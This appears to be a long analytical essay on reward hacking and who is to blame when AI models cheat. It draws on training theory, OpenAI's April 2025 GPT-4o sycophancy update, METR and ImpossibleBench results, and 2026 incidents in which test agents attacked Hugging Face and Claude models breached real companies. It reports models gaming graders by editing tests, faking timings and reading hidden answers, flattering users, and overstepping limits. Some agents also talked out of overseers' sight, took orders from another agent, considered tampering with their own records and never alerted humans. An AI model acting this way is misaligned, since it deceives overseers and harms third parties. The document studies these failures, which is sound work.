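Suppose a model has two ways to attempt a hard coding task. An honest attempt earns the reward 40% of the time. An exploit, such as altering the tests, earns it 95% of the time, but the model initially uses it in only 1% of attempts. (These numbers are invented.) Training uses natural policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts each update for how strongly the parameters affect the model's behaviour. With only two options, each step changes the log-odds of the exploit, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of an honest attempt. The change equals the step size multiplied by the exploit's average reward minus the honest attempt's average reward.

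With a step size of 0.1, the log-odds of using the exploit rise by 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.055 per step. They start at ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99), or about −4.595, and reach 0 when the model uses the exploit half the time. That takes about 84 steps (4.595 ÷ 0.055).

If the graders catch half of the exploits that would have succeeded and give them no reward, the exploit's average reward falls to 0.475, its log-odds rise by only 0.0075 per step, and the habit takes about 613 steps to reach 50%. If the graders catch a share *c* above 57.9%, the average reward, 0.95 × (1 − *c*), falls below 0.40, and the exploit dies out even though some attempts still succeed.

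The result changes if nobody can do the task honestly. Honest attempts then get no reward, so exploiting the metric gets more reward as long as some exploits go uncaught.

| Share of exploits caught | Steps to 50% if honest attempts succeed 40% of the time | Steps to 50% if honest attempts never succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84 | 49 |
| 50% | 613 | 97 |
| 90% | Never (the exploit dies out) | 484 |
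| 99% | Never (the exploit dies out) | 4,837 |

The last column is the training equivalent of Deming's demand for 50 white beads a day. Better policing delays the cheating but doesn't stop it, because honest work earns no reward.

The step counts depend on the algorithm. Under plain policy gradient, the first case would take nearly 1,000 steps instead of 84, because a rare behaviour appears in few attempts and so is rarely reinforced. The break-even point would stay at 57.9%.

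Real models are more complicated, because honest solutions and exploits depend on many of the same parameters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses training under an automatic grader that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which the paper calls hacks. Hacks and correct answers earn the same reward in its model, yet hacks can still take a growing share of the accepted answers. One cause is "hack bias": hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a larger share favours further growth. The other is "leakage", which occurs when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. Leakage can also favour correct answers over hacks, and if this effect is strong enough, hacks decline.

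Researchers have tested the mechanism by building flaws into a grader. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly put it at the start of sound working. When it was "python", they wrote what looked like computer code and made up its output. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a sound grader. Accuracy could collapse even when the grader had accepted very few wrong answers at the start. The outcome depended on how much more reward the model earned by exploiting the flaw and how often it already did so, the two quantities in the invented example. A trigger word that worked only half the time did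 not spread, because it offered too little advantage.

There is also some evidence that scarce reward for honest work leads models to cheat. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports an experiment in which only a limited number of correct answers could count towards each update. As the researchers lowered the limit from 50 to 10, two small models went back to cheating sooner after a period of honest work. When the researchers instead made the problems easier, one model kept solving them honestly, while the other still solved fewer correctly and returned to cheating. The limit changed neither the models nor the exploit, so the experiment is good evidence that the amount of reward available for honest work affects how soon a model cheats.

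### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

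OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

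Suppose, for example, that a frank reply earns 0.30 more reward than a flattering one, and that each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.12. The frank reply is still ahead by 0.18 after any one change and by 0.06 after any two. After all three, the flattering reply is ahead by 0.06, and training starts to favour it. A company that tested each change separately would not see the reversal.

The error was in OpenAI's training objective, not its written specification. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The episode is a strong example for blaming the objective, because OpenAI had stated the right goal and then rewarded something else.

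The evidence for the cause is less complete. The previous version of the model behaved better, so something in the update was probably responsible. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of the thumbs-up signal alone. Some outsiders thought the signal was a bad idea anyway. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comment appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, said that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

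OpenAI also admitted that its review had failed. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later described this as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which had also gone into the new reward signal. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during the test too. The testers' doubts were the only evidence in the review that did not depend on users' approval or on evaluations that left out sycophancy.

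OpenAI cannot easily say that the fault was unforeseeable. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its testers had raised doubts, although they had not named sycophancy. This looks closer to negligence than to an innocent mistake. OpenAI accepted that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly, and neither post blamed the model.

Most of the repairs were to the training objective and the release review. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. The quickest repair, however, was to the model's behaviour, through a change to the system prompt that took effect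 before the company had finished working out what was wrong with the training.

### Why no useful reward is fully safe

If the training objective is at fault, the obvious remedy is a better one. The main objection to this remedy is that no practical objective can be entirely safe.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues stated this objection mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call the reward the designer actually uses a "proxy" and each way the model could behave a "policy". A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

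Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three, so the true reward is one point per clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, provided that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

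The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can behave randomly. Suppose robot A cleans the attic on six days out of ten and does nothing else, while robot B cleans the attic on five days out of ten and the kitchen every day. The proxy averages 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so it ranks A higher. But the true reward averages 0.6 for A and 1.5 for B.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, when every random policy is possible, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. The second kind is useless for training, and the first requires the designer to have captured the true goal completely. The proof covers only environments with a finite number of states and actions, but random behaviour is normal for language models, so the result is hard to dismiss as a technicality.

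Their second theorem was more encouraging. If the model can choose from only a finite list of policies, there is always a safe proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) made a small correction to this theorem, adding a condition that rules out a degenerate case, and confirmed that the first theorem is a special case of a more general one. The general theorem also applies to simulation errors. On large sets of policies, almost any imperfect simulation will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. The robot that slid along the ground had found such an error. Even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe imperfect simulation exists, so a designer who corrects the reward may still have an exploitable environment.

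Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reached a similar conclusion through economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had shown in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang apply this result to AI, arguing that if the evaluation covers fewer qualities than the designer cares about, and training responds to the evaluation, the model will put too little effort into the unmeasured qualities. They call this "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

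They expect the problem to grow as models use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. If every pair interacts, a designer has 55 qualities to check with 10 tools (the 10 tools and 45 pairs) and 210 with 20 tools. A designer who can run three checks per tool covers 30 of the 55 qualities with 10 tools, or 55%, but only 60 of the 210 with 20 tools, or 29%.

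Their proof is about neglect more than cheating. A model that skimps on an unmeasured quality resembles a support worker who solves the easy tickets properly and lets the hard ones wait. The proof doesn't imply that the model will delete the tests. It also weakens the simple case for blaming the designer. If every reward is imperfect, an imperfect reward alone is not evidence of carelessness, and a fair critic has to ask what the designer did about the known imperfection.

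The 2022 theorem also allows for hackable proxies that are safe in practice. Skalse and colleagues called their definition arguably too strict and wrote that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, successful training on the attic-and-bedroom proxy would produce a robot that cleans both rooms every day, which is worth at least 2 points of true reward, more than robot B's 1.5. The proxy is hackable because it ranks robot A above robot B, but fully optimizing it still gives the owner a cleaner house than either robot would.

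Other researchers have therefore looked for weaker guarantees. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that hacking occurs only if the policy that scores best on a reasonable proxy does worse on the true reward than a reference policy, such as the one the designer started with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, hacking in this sense cannot occur with its method of correcting a proxy with feedback. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes training against a set of plausible proxies, so that an exploit that works on only one of them is less useful.

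Another option is to stop optimizing early. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, increasing the pressure to score well on a proxy either moves the true reward in one direction throughout or reverses its direction exactly once. If the true reward rises and then falls, a designer could stop at the peak. But finding the peak requires some measurement of the true reward, which the designer was using a proxy to avoid.

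### Making the exploit unprofitable

Those who blame the objective can accept the theorem and still recommend repairing the objective. It is enough for the reward to score honest work above the exploits that training is likely to find, even if it ranks some other policies incorrectly.

In the coding example, that meant catching more than 57.9% of exploits. If the model loses 1 point for a caught exploit instead of earning nothing, the exploit's average reward is 0.95 × (1 − 2*c*), and the break-even point falls to 28.9%. This penalty also helps when nobody can do the task honestly. An exploit then loses points on average once the graders catch more than half of exploits, so an honest failure, which earns 0, is the better choice.

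Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, explain why the penalty matters so much when training compares attempts at the same task, as it did in the sorting exercise. Suppose 16 attempts at a problem include four exploits, which each earn 1, and 12 honest failures, which earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each exploit gets a push of +0.75. If an audit catches all four and resets their rewards to 0, every reward equals the average and no attempt gets a push. If it resets them to −1, the average becomes −0.25 and each exploit gets a push of −0.75, which makes the model unlearn the habit.

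They also worked out where a limited number of audits helps most. Training reinforces an exploit most strongly when few other attempts in its group succeed, so they audited those groups first. In one coding environment, auditing about a third of the accepted answers in this order and applying the penalty reduced cheating to almost nothing within about ten steps. When they audited groups in random order with the same penalty, the model was still cheating in 36% to 52% of its attempts near the end of training.

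These audits depend on a second, more reliable check, and Moya and colleagues proved that some such check is necessary. The complete record of training, including every answer, reward and update, would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell the difference. The same problem arose when all six bead workers hid red beads at random. An audit checks the answers directly, just as the workers' customers examined the goods instead of the reports.

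A high average detection rate can also be misleading. Suppose the exploit in the coding example comes in ten equally common variants, and the grader always catches nine of them and never the tenth. At the start of training it catches 90% of exploits, well above the break-even point. But the tenth variant still earns reward 95% of the time, and training would raise it from 0.1% of attempts to about half in 126 steps. Gupta and Joshi likewise found across their 58 studies that the harm depended less on how often a grader made mistakes than on whether the model could learn to trigger them. In one of those studies, researchers trained AI judges to reject the meaningless phrases that had fooled them, and a new search then found other phrases that fooled the judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

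The remedy therefore works best where a reliable check exists, even if it is expensive, as is often the case for code and arithmetic. It is harder to check whether a reply flatters its reader, because the reader may be the last to notice. In April 2025, OpenAI's closest equivalent to an audit was the opinion of its expert testers, and the company overruled them.

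## The case for faulting the model

A flawed training objective can teach a model to cheat, but the tendency stays in the model's parameters after training ends. The model may then cheat on tasks its trainers never set, including tasks with sound scoring. Researchers call a lasting tendency that extends to situations outside training a disposition.

People who fault the model argue that a tendency to cheat is a defect of the model itself, whatever caused it, much as worn brakes are a defect of a car. On this view, giving the model a better objective for its next task won't be enough to fix it. Whether a model can deserve blame for the defect is a separate question. Their argument needs evidence that models can tell when an exploit is unwanted, that some models cheat more than others under the same conditions, and that models cheat even when no reward depends on it.

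### Whether models can tell that an exploit is unwanted

The program that steered the racing boat in circles had no general knowledge of racing, so it could not have recognised that collecting power-ups defeated the point of the game. Modern language models can usually describe what their users want, so if they cheat anyway, it can't be because nobody made the goal clear.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, an OpenAI model. METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3's program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

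On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user intended. METR thought a model might treat some tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. The ten answers therefore support a claim about only one task.

METR also tried clearer instructions on another task, with 20 runs of o3 for each version of the prompt. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned an exploit in most runs. It planned one in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, though METR conceded that o3 could probably detect that this scenario was contrived.

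The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on asking the model afterwards, which may lead it to notice a mismatch that played no part in producing the plan. Ten answers from one model to one question are also not ten independent pieces of evidence. What a model writes before it acts is better evidence, and so is conduct that would make little sense if the model thought the exploit was allowed.

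### What the Hugging Face agents wrote and did

Both kinds of evidence exist for an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on several models. In each task, an agent, a model that uses software tools to work through many steps by itself, must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the open internet. But about 1,200 of them ended up sharing an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

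*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The instructions had allowed agents to exploit only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended, and no agent that decided the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but that, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, "We should continue." Human workers who game an impossible quota give much the same excuses.

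The agents' conduct also suggests that they knew their method wasn't allowed. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the secret codes without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a code obtained that way. They then spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and at least 20% of the agents in the records expressed clear interest in tampering with those records. An agent that thought its method was allowed would have had no reason to disguise it. This inference doesn't depend on how any agent answered a question.

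The investigators checked for awareness in only 10 to 30 records and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the rest. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and worried that this made their picture too charitable. If so, the bias would have led them to understate the agents' awareness. A chain of thought can also leave out what drove a decision, but reasoning that states a rule and then gives grounds for breaking it is harder to dismiss.

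An agent can know that an act is out of bounds without wanting to do damage, just as a Sears adviser could oversell springs without wishing the customer ill. An earlier, more lenient account in Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and a Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well be right that there was no malice. The investigators also found very little reasoning about how to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

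### Different models on the same impossible tasks

If the test alone explained cheating, different models should cheat on it about equally often. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) checked this by altering the tests for standard coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. One task asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers. The right answer for one example is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions over the tests, so a program could pass only by violating the instructions.

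The study used 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software projects. Each task came in two versions, one with a single wrong expected result and one with tests that contradicted each other. Altered repair tasks were discarded if the original, correct repair could still pass them.

On the contradictory repair tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-4.1 cheated in only 13 transcripts across two set-ups of the same 349 tasks, which suggests a rate of about 2%. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the researchers had forbidden, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

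A low cheating rate can mean that a model is less skilled, because the benchmark counts only successful cheating, and a weak model might try to fool the tests and fail. More capable models generally cheated more often. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more capable than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and cheated less, so a developer can apparently make a model both more skilled and less inclined to cheat.

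The wording of the instructions mattered too, as did an option to stop and ask for human help.

| Contradictory tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short problems, loosest instructions | over 85% | over 85% | – |
| Short problems, strictest instructions | 1% | 33% | – |
| Repairs, looser instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
| Repairs, strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
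| Repairs, strict instructions and an option to stop | 9% | 12% | a much smaller fall |

Much of this supports blaming whoever set the task. The loosest instructions told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. Any model had to disobey one of the two instructions, so choosing to pass the tests is weak evidence of a bad disposition. But the next version of the instructions dropped the demand to pass the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time.

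The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the specification, and not to shape its code to pass them. Under these instructions, GPT-5's rate of gaming the tests on the short problems fell from 92% to 1%. To obey, the model had to distinguish a real solution from one bent to fit a faulty test, so the drop is behavioral evidence that GPT-5 could tell the difference. The drop also supports a more innocent explanation, that GPT-5 had assumed the user wanted the tests passed until it was told otherwise.

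The innocent explanation fits o3 less well. Under the strictest wording, o3 still cheated on 33% of the short problems, while the other model cheated on 1%. Both had the same tasks, tests and instructions, so the difference must come from the models. Under the loose wording, both cheated so often that the difference was hard to see. The option to stop also affected models differently, greatly reducing cheating by OpenAI's models but helping much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

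The easier a repair task was in its original form, the more often the models cheated on the impossible version. The researchers suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated project even to take a shortcut in it.

### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score

METR uses a suite of software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In some cases the model obtained hidden tests or source code that revealed the expected answer.

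METR couldn't settle on a single score because the result depended on how it counted the cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, passes four by cheating and fails three. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 30%. Counting them as successes gives 70%, and leaving them out gives three successes in six, or 50%.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
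| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Other benchmark results led it to think that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, so the highest estimate probably reflects cheating more than skill.

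The comparison with earlier models suggests that something about GPT-5.6 Sol contributes to the cheating, but the evidence is less clean than ImpossibleBench's. A better programmer will find loopholes that a weaker one misses, even if both are equally willing to use them. METR can only count the cheating it detects, and it thought the wording of prompts and tasks also affected the rate. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff reviewed the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

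METR's 2025 post allows a rough comparison of models with people under the same incentive. METR had paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so. But METR saw nothing among them like o3's record on one AI research task, where the model eventually cheated in every run.

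### Cheating where no reward is paid

METR doesn't train the models it tests, so a model is not rewarded for a high score. METR therefore treats cheating on its tests as evidence of what the model learned earlier, in training environments that were probably similar.

In one group of runs, o3 wrote code to read the answers to a set of programming problems, although nobody had supplied any. No loophole in the task could have encouraged this. METR counted it as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training, but admitted that looking for answers that don't exist may not amount to cheating.

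Circumstances still affect whether a model's habit of cheating shows. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in at least 30% of runs on AI research tasks. In the research tasks, the model could see the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The research tasks may also have been harder.

The Hugging Face agents gained nothing from their efforts either. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's scorer checked only whether the secret code was right, not how the agent had found it. Agents that already had the code could have submitted it days earlier and passed. They were pursuing a score, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's version also checked the method.

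An analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators had AI agents classify these motives and didn't check the results closely. They also found that some agents gave up their own chance of finishing a task to run experiments for the others.

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication arose from training that deliberately taught models to work together. If that is right, the reward for cooperation may have been sound. A company could reward cooperation between agents assigned to the same job and still end up with a model that cooperated with unrelated agents in an attack. This would be the clearest case for blaming the model's disposition instead of the reward. But this is OpenAI's belief, and the outside investigators did not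 examine how training had produced the behaviour.

The agents showed the same weakness in dealing with each other. One agent recognised that the instructions covered the test program and not Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent, with no authority over it, then posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A human employee who took orders from a stranger like this would be showing poor judgment, whatever the employer's pay scheme.

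Not every agent joined the attack. Some wrote that it was unethical and left, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher through a compromised system, which the agent that had proposed it obeyed. But the investigators found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined it quickly. If 90% of human employees had done this, we might suspect the workplace, because employees differ from one another. These agents were nearly all copies of one model, so a shared defect would also explain why they acted alike. We can't tell from the 90% figure alone whether the situation or the model was responsible.

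### How OpenAI and Anthropic explained the incidents

OpenAI blamed both the model and the conditions of the test. It listed four patterns in its models' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. It also found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the environment's limits had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training had reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the July tests.

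The test conditions made matters worse. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents on impossible tasks were like a model whose honest attempts never earn reward. Yet ImpossibleBench shows that an impossible task does not force a model to cheat, since GPT-4.1 rarely cheated successfully and GPT-5 mostly stopped cheating when it had a way out.

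OpenAI had also switched off or left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That is strong evidence that the tendency isn't fixed, but even the reduced tendency could still be harmful when many agents are running. If 5% of agents would compromise infrastructure without these safeguards (an invented figure), a hundredfold fall would leave 0.05%, or five in every 10,000. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and one agent's request for help was enough to start the main message board.

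Anthropic put more weight on the test when it explained its own incidents. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" that gave the models access to the open internet. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* adds that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation.

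If the model had good reason to think its targets were fictional, the incidents were not obviously gaming, because the test asked it to break into fictional targets. The misconfiguration turned a permitted act into a real intrusion, and whoever configured the test is the natural person to fault for that.

But the configuration may not explain everything. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models behaved differently once evidence emerged that the targets were real. A model that carried on despite that evidence would have a fault that a correct internet setting would only hide. The comparison is imperfect, though, because each model had a different scenario, and the evidence may have been clearer in some than in others.

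Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This concerns who should make repairs, and "as if" leaves open whether anyone else, such as its testing partner Irregular, shared the fault. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

Both companies have an interest in how the public understands these events. A configuration error sounds easy to fix and leaves the model's reputation intact. In OpenAI's account, most of the conduct came from a research model that it never meant to release, which distances its products from the incident. Wijk and colleagues attributed about 95% of the agents involved to that model, but the other 5% or so were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. These percentages don't show that the research model was 19 times as likely to misbehave, because that depends on how many agents of each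 kind OpenAI launched.

### Whether the fault is still the trainer's

The obvious objection is that models don't train themselves. If o3 had a habit of looking for answers, it came from OpenAI's training, so faulting the model seems to blame it for OpenAI's mistake.

Training caused the model to cheat, but someone can accept that and still fault the model. If a developer finds that its coding tests reward cheating and corrects them all, the model it has already trained still has the same parameters and will cheat on users' tasks as readily as before. The corrected tests protect the next model, but somebody still has to retrain, restrict or withdraw the existing one.

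OpenAI's response went beyond the training objective. It locked away the research model's parameters and began training its other models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions. OpenAI would have had little reason to do this if it thought the fault lay only in the test.

Faulting the model doesn't clear the developer either, since blaming one more doesn't mean blaming the other less. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what that meant. By the standard applied to the managers at Sears and Wells Fargo,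 the warnings make OpenAI's fault more serious. They are also evidence that the conduct had begun in training, weeks before anyone launched the July tests.

Both the model and the designers contributed to the agents' silence. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to report, but didn't look for one. The designers could have supplied a reporting channel, and the model could have been more likely to use it, so neither failure excuses the other.

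It is unclear how much of the disposition came from rewarded cheating. If a developer rewarded conduct it later deplored, a sounder objective might have prevented that conduct, which strengthens the case for blaming the objective. If the conduct grew out of harmless training, correcting the faulty rewards wouldn't have been enough. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations into such causes. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the cause.

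## Whether a worker's excuse applies to a trained model

A Sears adviser who sold unneeded springs had a partial excuse, because the quota put his job at risk. Faulty training can push a model towards cheating much as a quota pushes a worker, but the adviser's excuse may not extend to the model. It depends on what he knew, what else he could have done, what he stood to lose and how he behaved before the quota, and not all of these have a counterpart in a model.

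### Knowledge, alternatives, fear and character

An adviser can plead ignorance if his managers taught him that sound springs needed replacing. A model has a similar excuse when its instructions contradict each other, or when the task looks like a puzzle that invites unusual solutions. This excuse does not cover the Hugging Face agents that wrote that their attack was outside the intended scope and then carried on. A sceptic's objection that writing down a rule falls short of understanding why it matters is a reason to doubt whether models can deserve blame for anything, rather than a reason to excuse one act.

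The adviser could have refused, at some risk to his job, and a model with an impossible task can usually stop and say so. But it is less clear what "could have" means for a model. Its output is partly random, so a model that cheats in 54% of attempts does something else in the other 46%. That doesn't show it had a choice, since a die can also land differently. Better evidence is that a model, unlike a die, can respond to reasons. GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on ImpossibleBench's short problems once the instructions covered faulty tests.

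The adviser's excuse rests mainly on fear of loss, the part that applies least to a trained model. Duress requires a threat, and a threat works on someone who expects to end up worse off. A model doesn't collect reward as a wage, so it loses nothing it had when it fails honestly. Training only makes honest failure a little less likely next time, and even that stops when training ends. When o3 searched for answers in METR's tests, it had no job or bonus at stake. A model that foresaw how training would change it, and cheated to avoid the change, would have something closer to a worker's fear, but none of the incidents described so far requires that explanation.

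Pressure is also a better excuse when it makes a decent person act out of character. An adviser who gave honest advice for ten years before the quota, and does so again once it has gone, can cite that record. A model that learned to cheat while its habits were still forming has no such record. Its developer may have kept a copy from before the faulty training, but that copy's good conduct is weak evidence about the later model, because the two have different parameters.

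Most of the adviser's excuse therefore doesn't apply to the model, but the model has a possible excuse that he lacks, which is that someone else made it the way it is.

### Pressuring a person and making one

A quota acts on someone who already has values and a history, while training forms the agent that later pressures will act on. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys thought experiments about manipulation that philosophers have used to explore a similar difference.

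Two of the cases come from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In one, a team of psychologists replaces the values of a very kind woman called Sally overnight with those of Chuck, who had freely set out to become wholehearted about cruelty and now enjoys killing people. The next day Sally kills a neighbour, fully in keeping with her new values. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killings but Sally is not responsible for hers. In the other case, a goddess called Diana creates a zygote, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do exactly what she wants 30 years later. Unlike Sally, Ernie had no earlier character for anyone to overwrite.

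The Sears quota gave the adviser a reason to cheat but, at least at first, did not change his values. That is less than either manipulation did, so his excuse is weaker than Sally's. By contrast, training on a faulty grader changes a model's tendencies. Developers usually start with a model already trained on a vast amount of text. The final model resembles Sally if that earlier model had something like a character, and Ernie otherwise.

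Neither comparison is exact, because Diana and the psychologists got what they wanted, while OpenAI did not set out to build a model that cheats. But a developer's intentions matter less to the model's blame than to the developer's own. In a variant of Sally's case, a freak electromagnetic storm changes a woman called Natalie in the same way. Anyone who excuses Sally will probably excuse Natalie too, although nobody manipulated her.

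### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue for a much broader conclusion. Michael McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* sets out Pereboom's four cases before criticising them. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control his reasoning from moment to moment with a radio-like device, which leads him to kill her.
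2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. They cannot control him afterwards, but in the circumstances his programming leads him to kill her.
3. Plum is an ordinary human being. His home and community trained him to reason in the same selfish way, when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Plum is an ordinary human being with a normal upbringing, in a world where determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future.

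In all four cases Plum acts in character, endorses his own desires, responds sensibly to reasons and can govern his conduct by moral reasons. Compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, have proposed these as the conditions for responsibility. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum deserves no blame in the first case, and argues that no difference between one case and the next is relevant. He concludes that Plum deserves no blame in the fourth case either, and that if determinism is true, nobody ever does.

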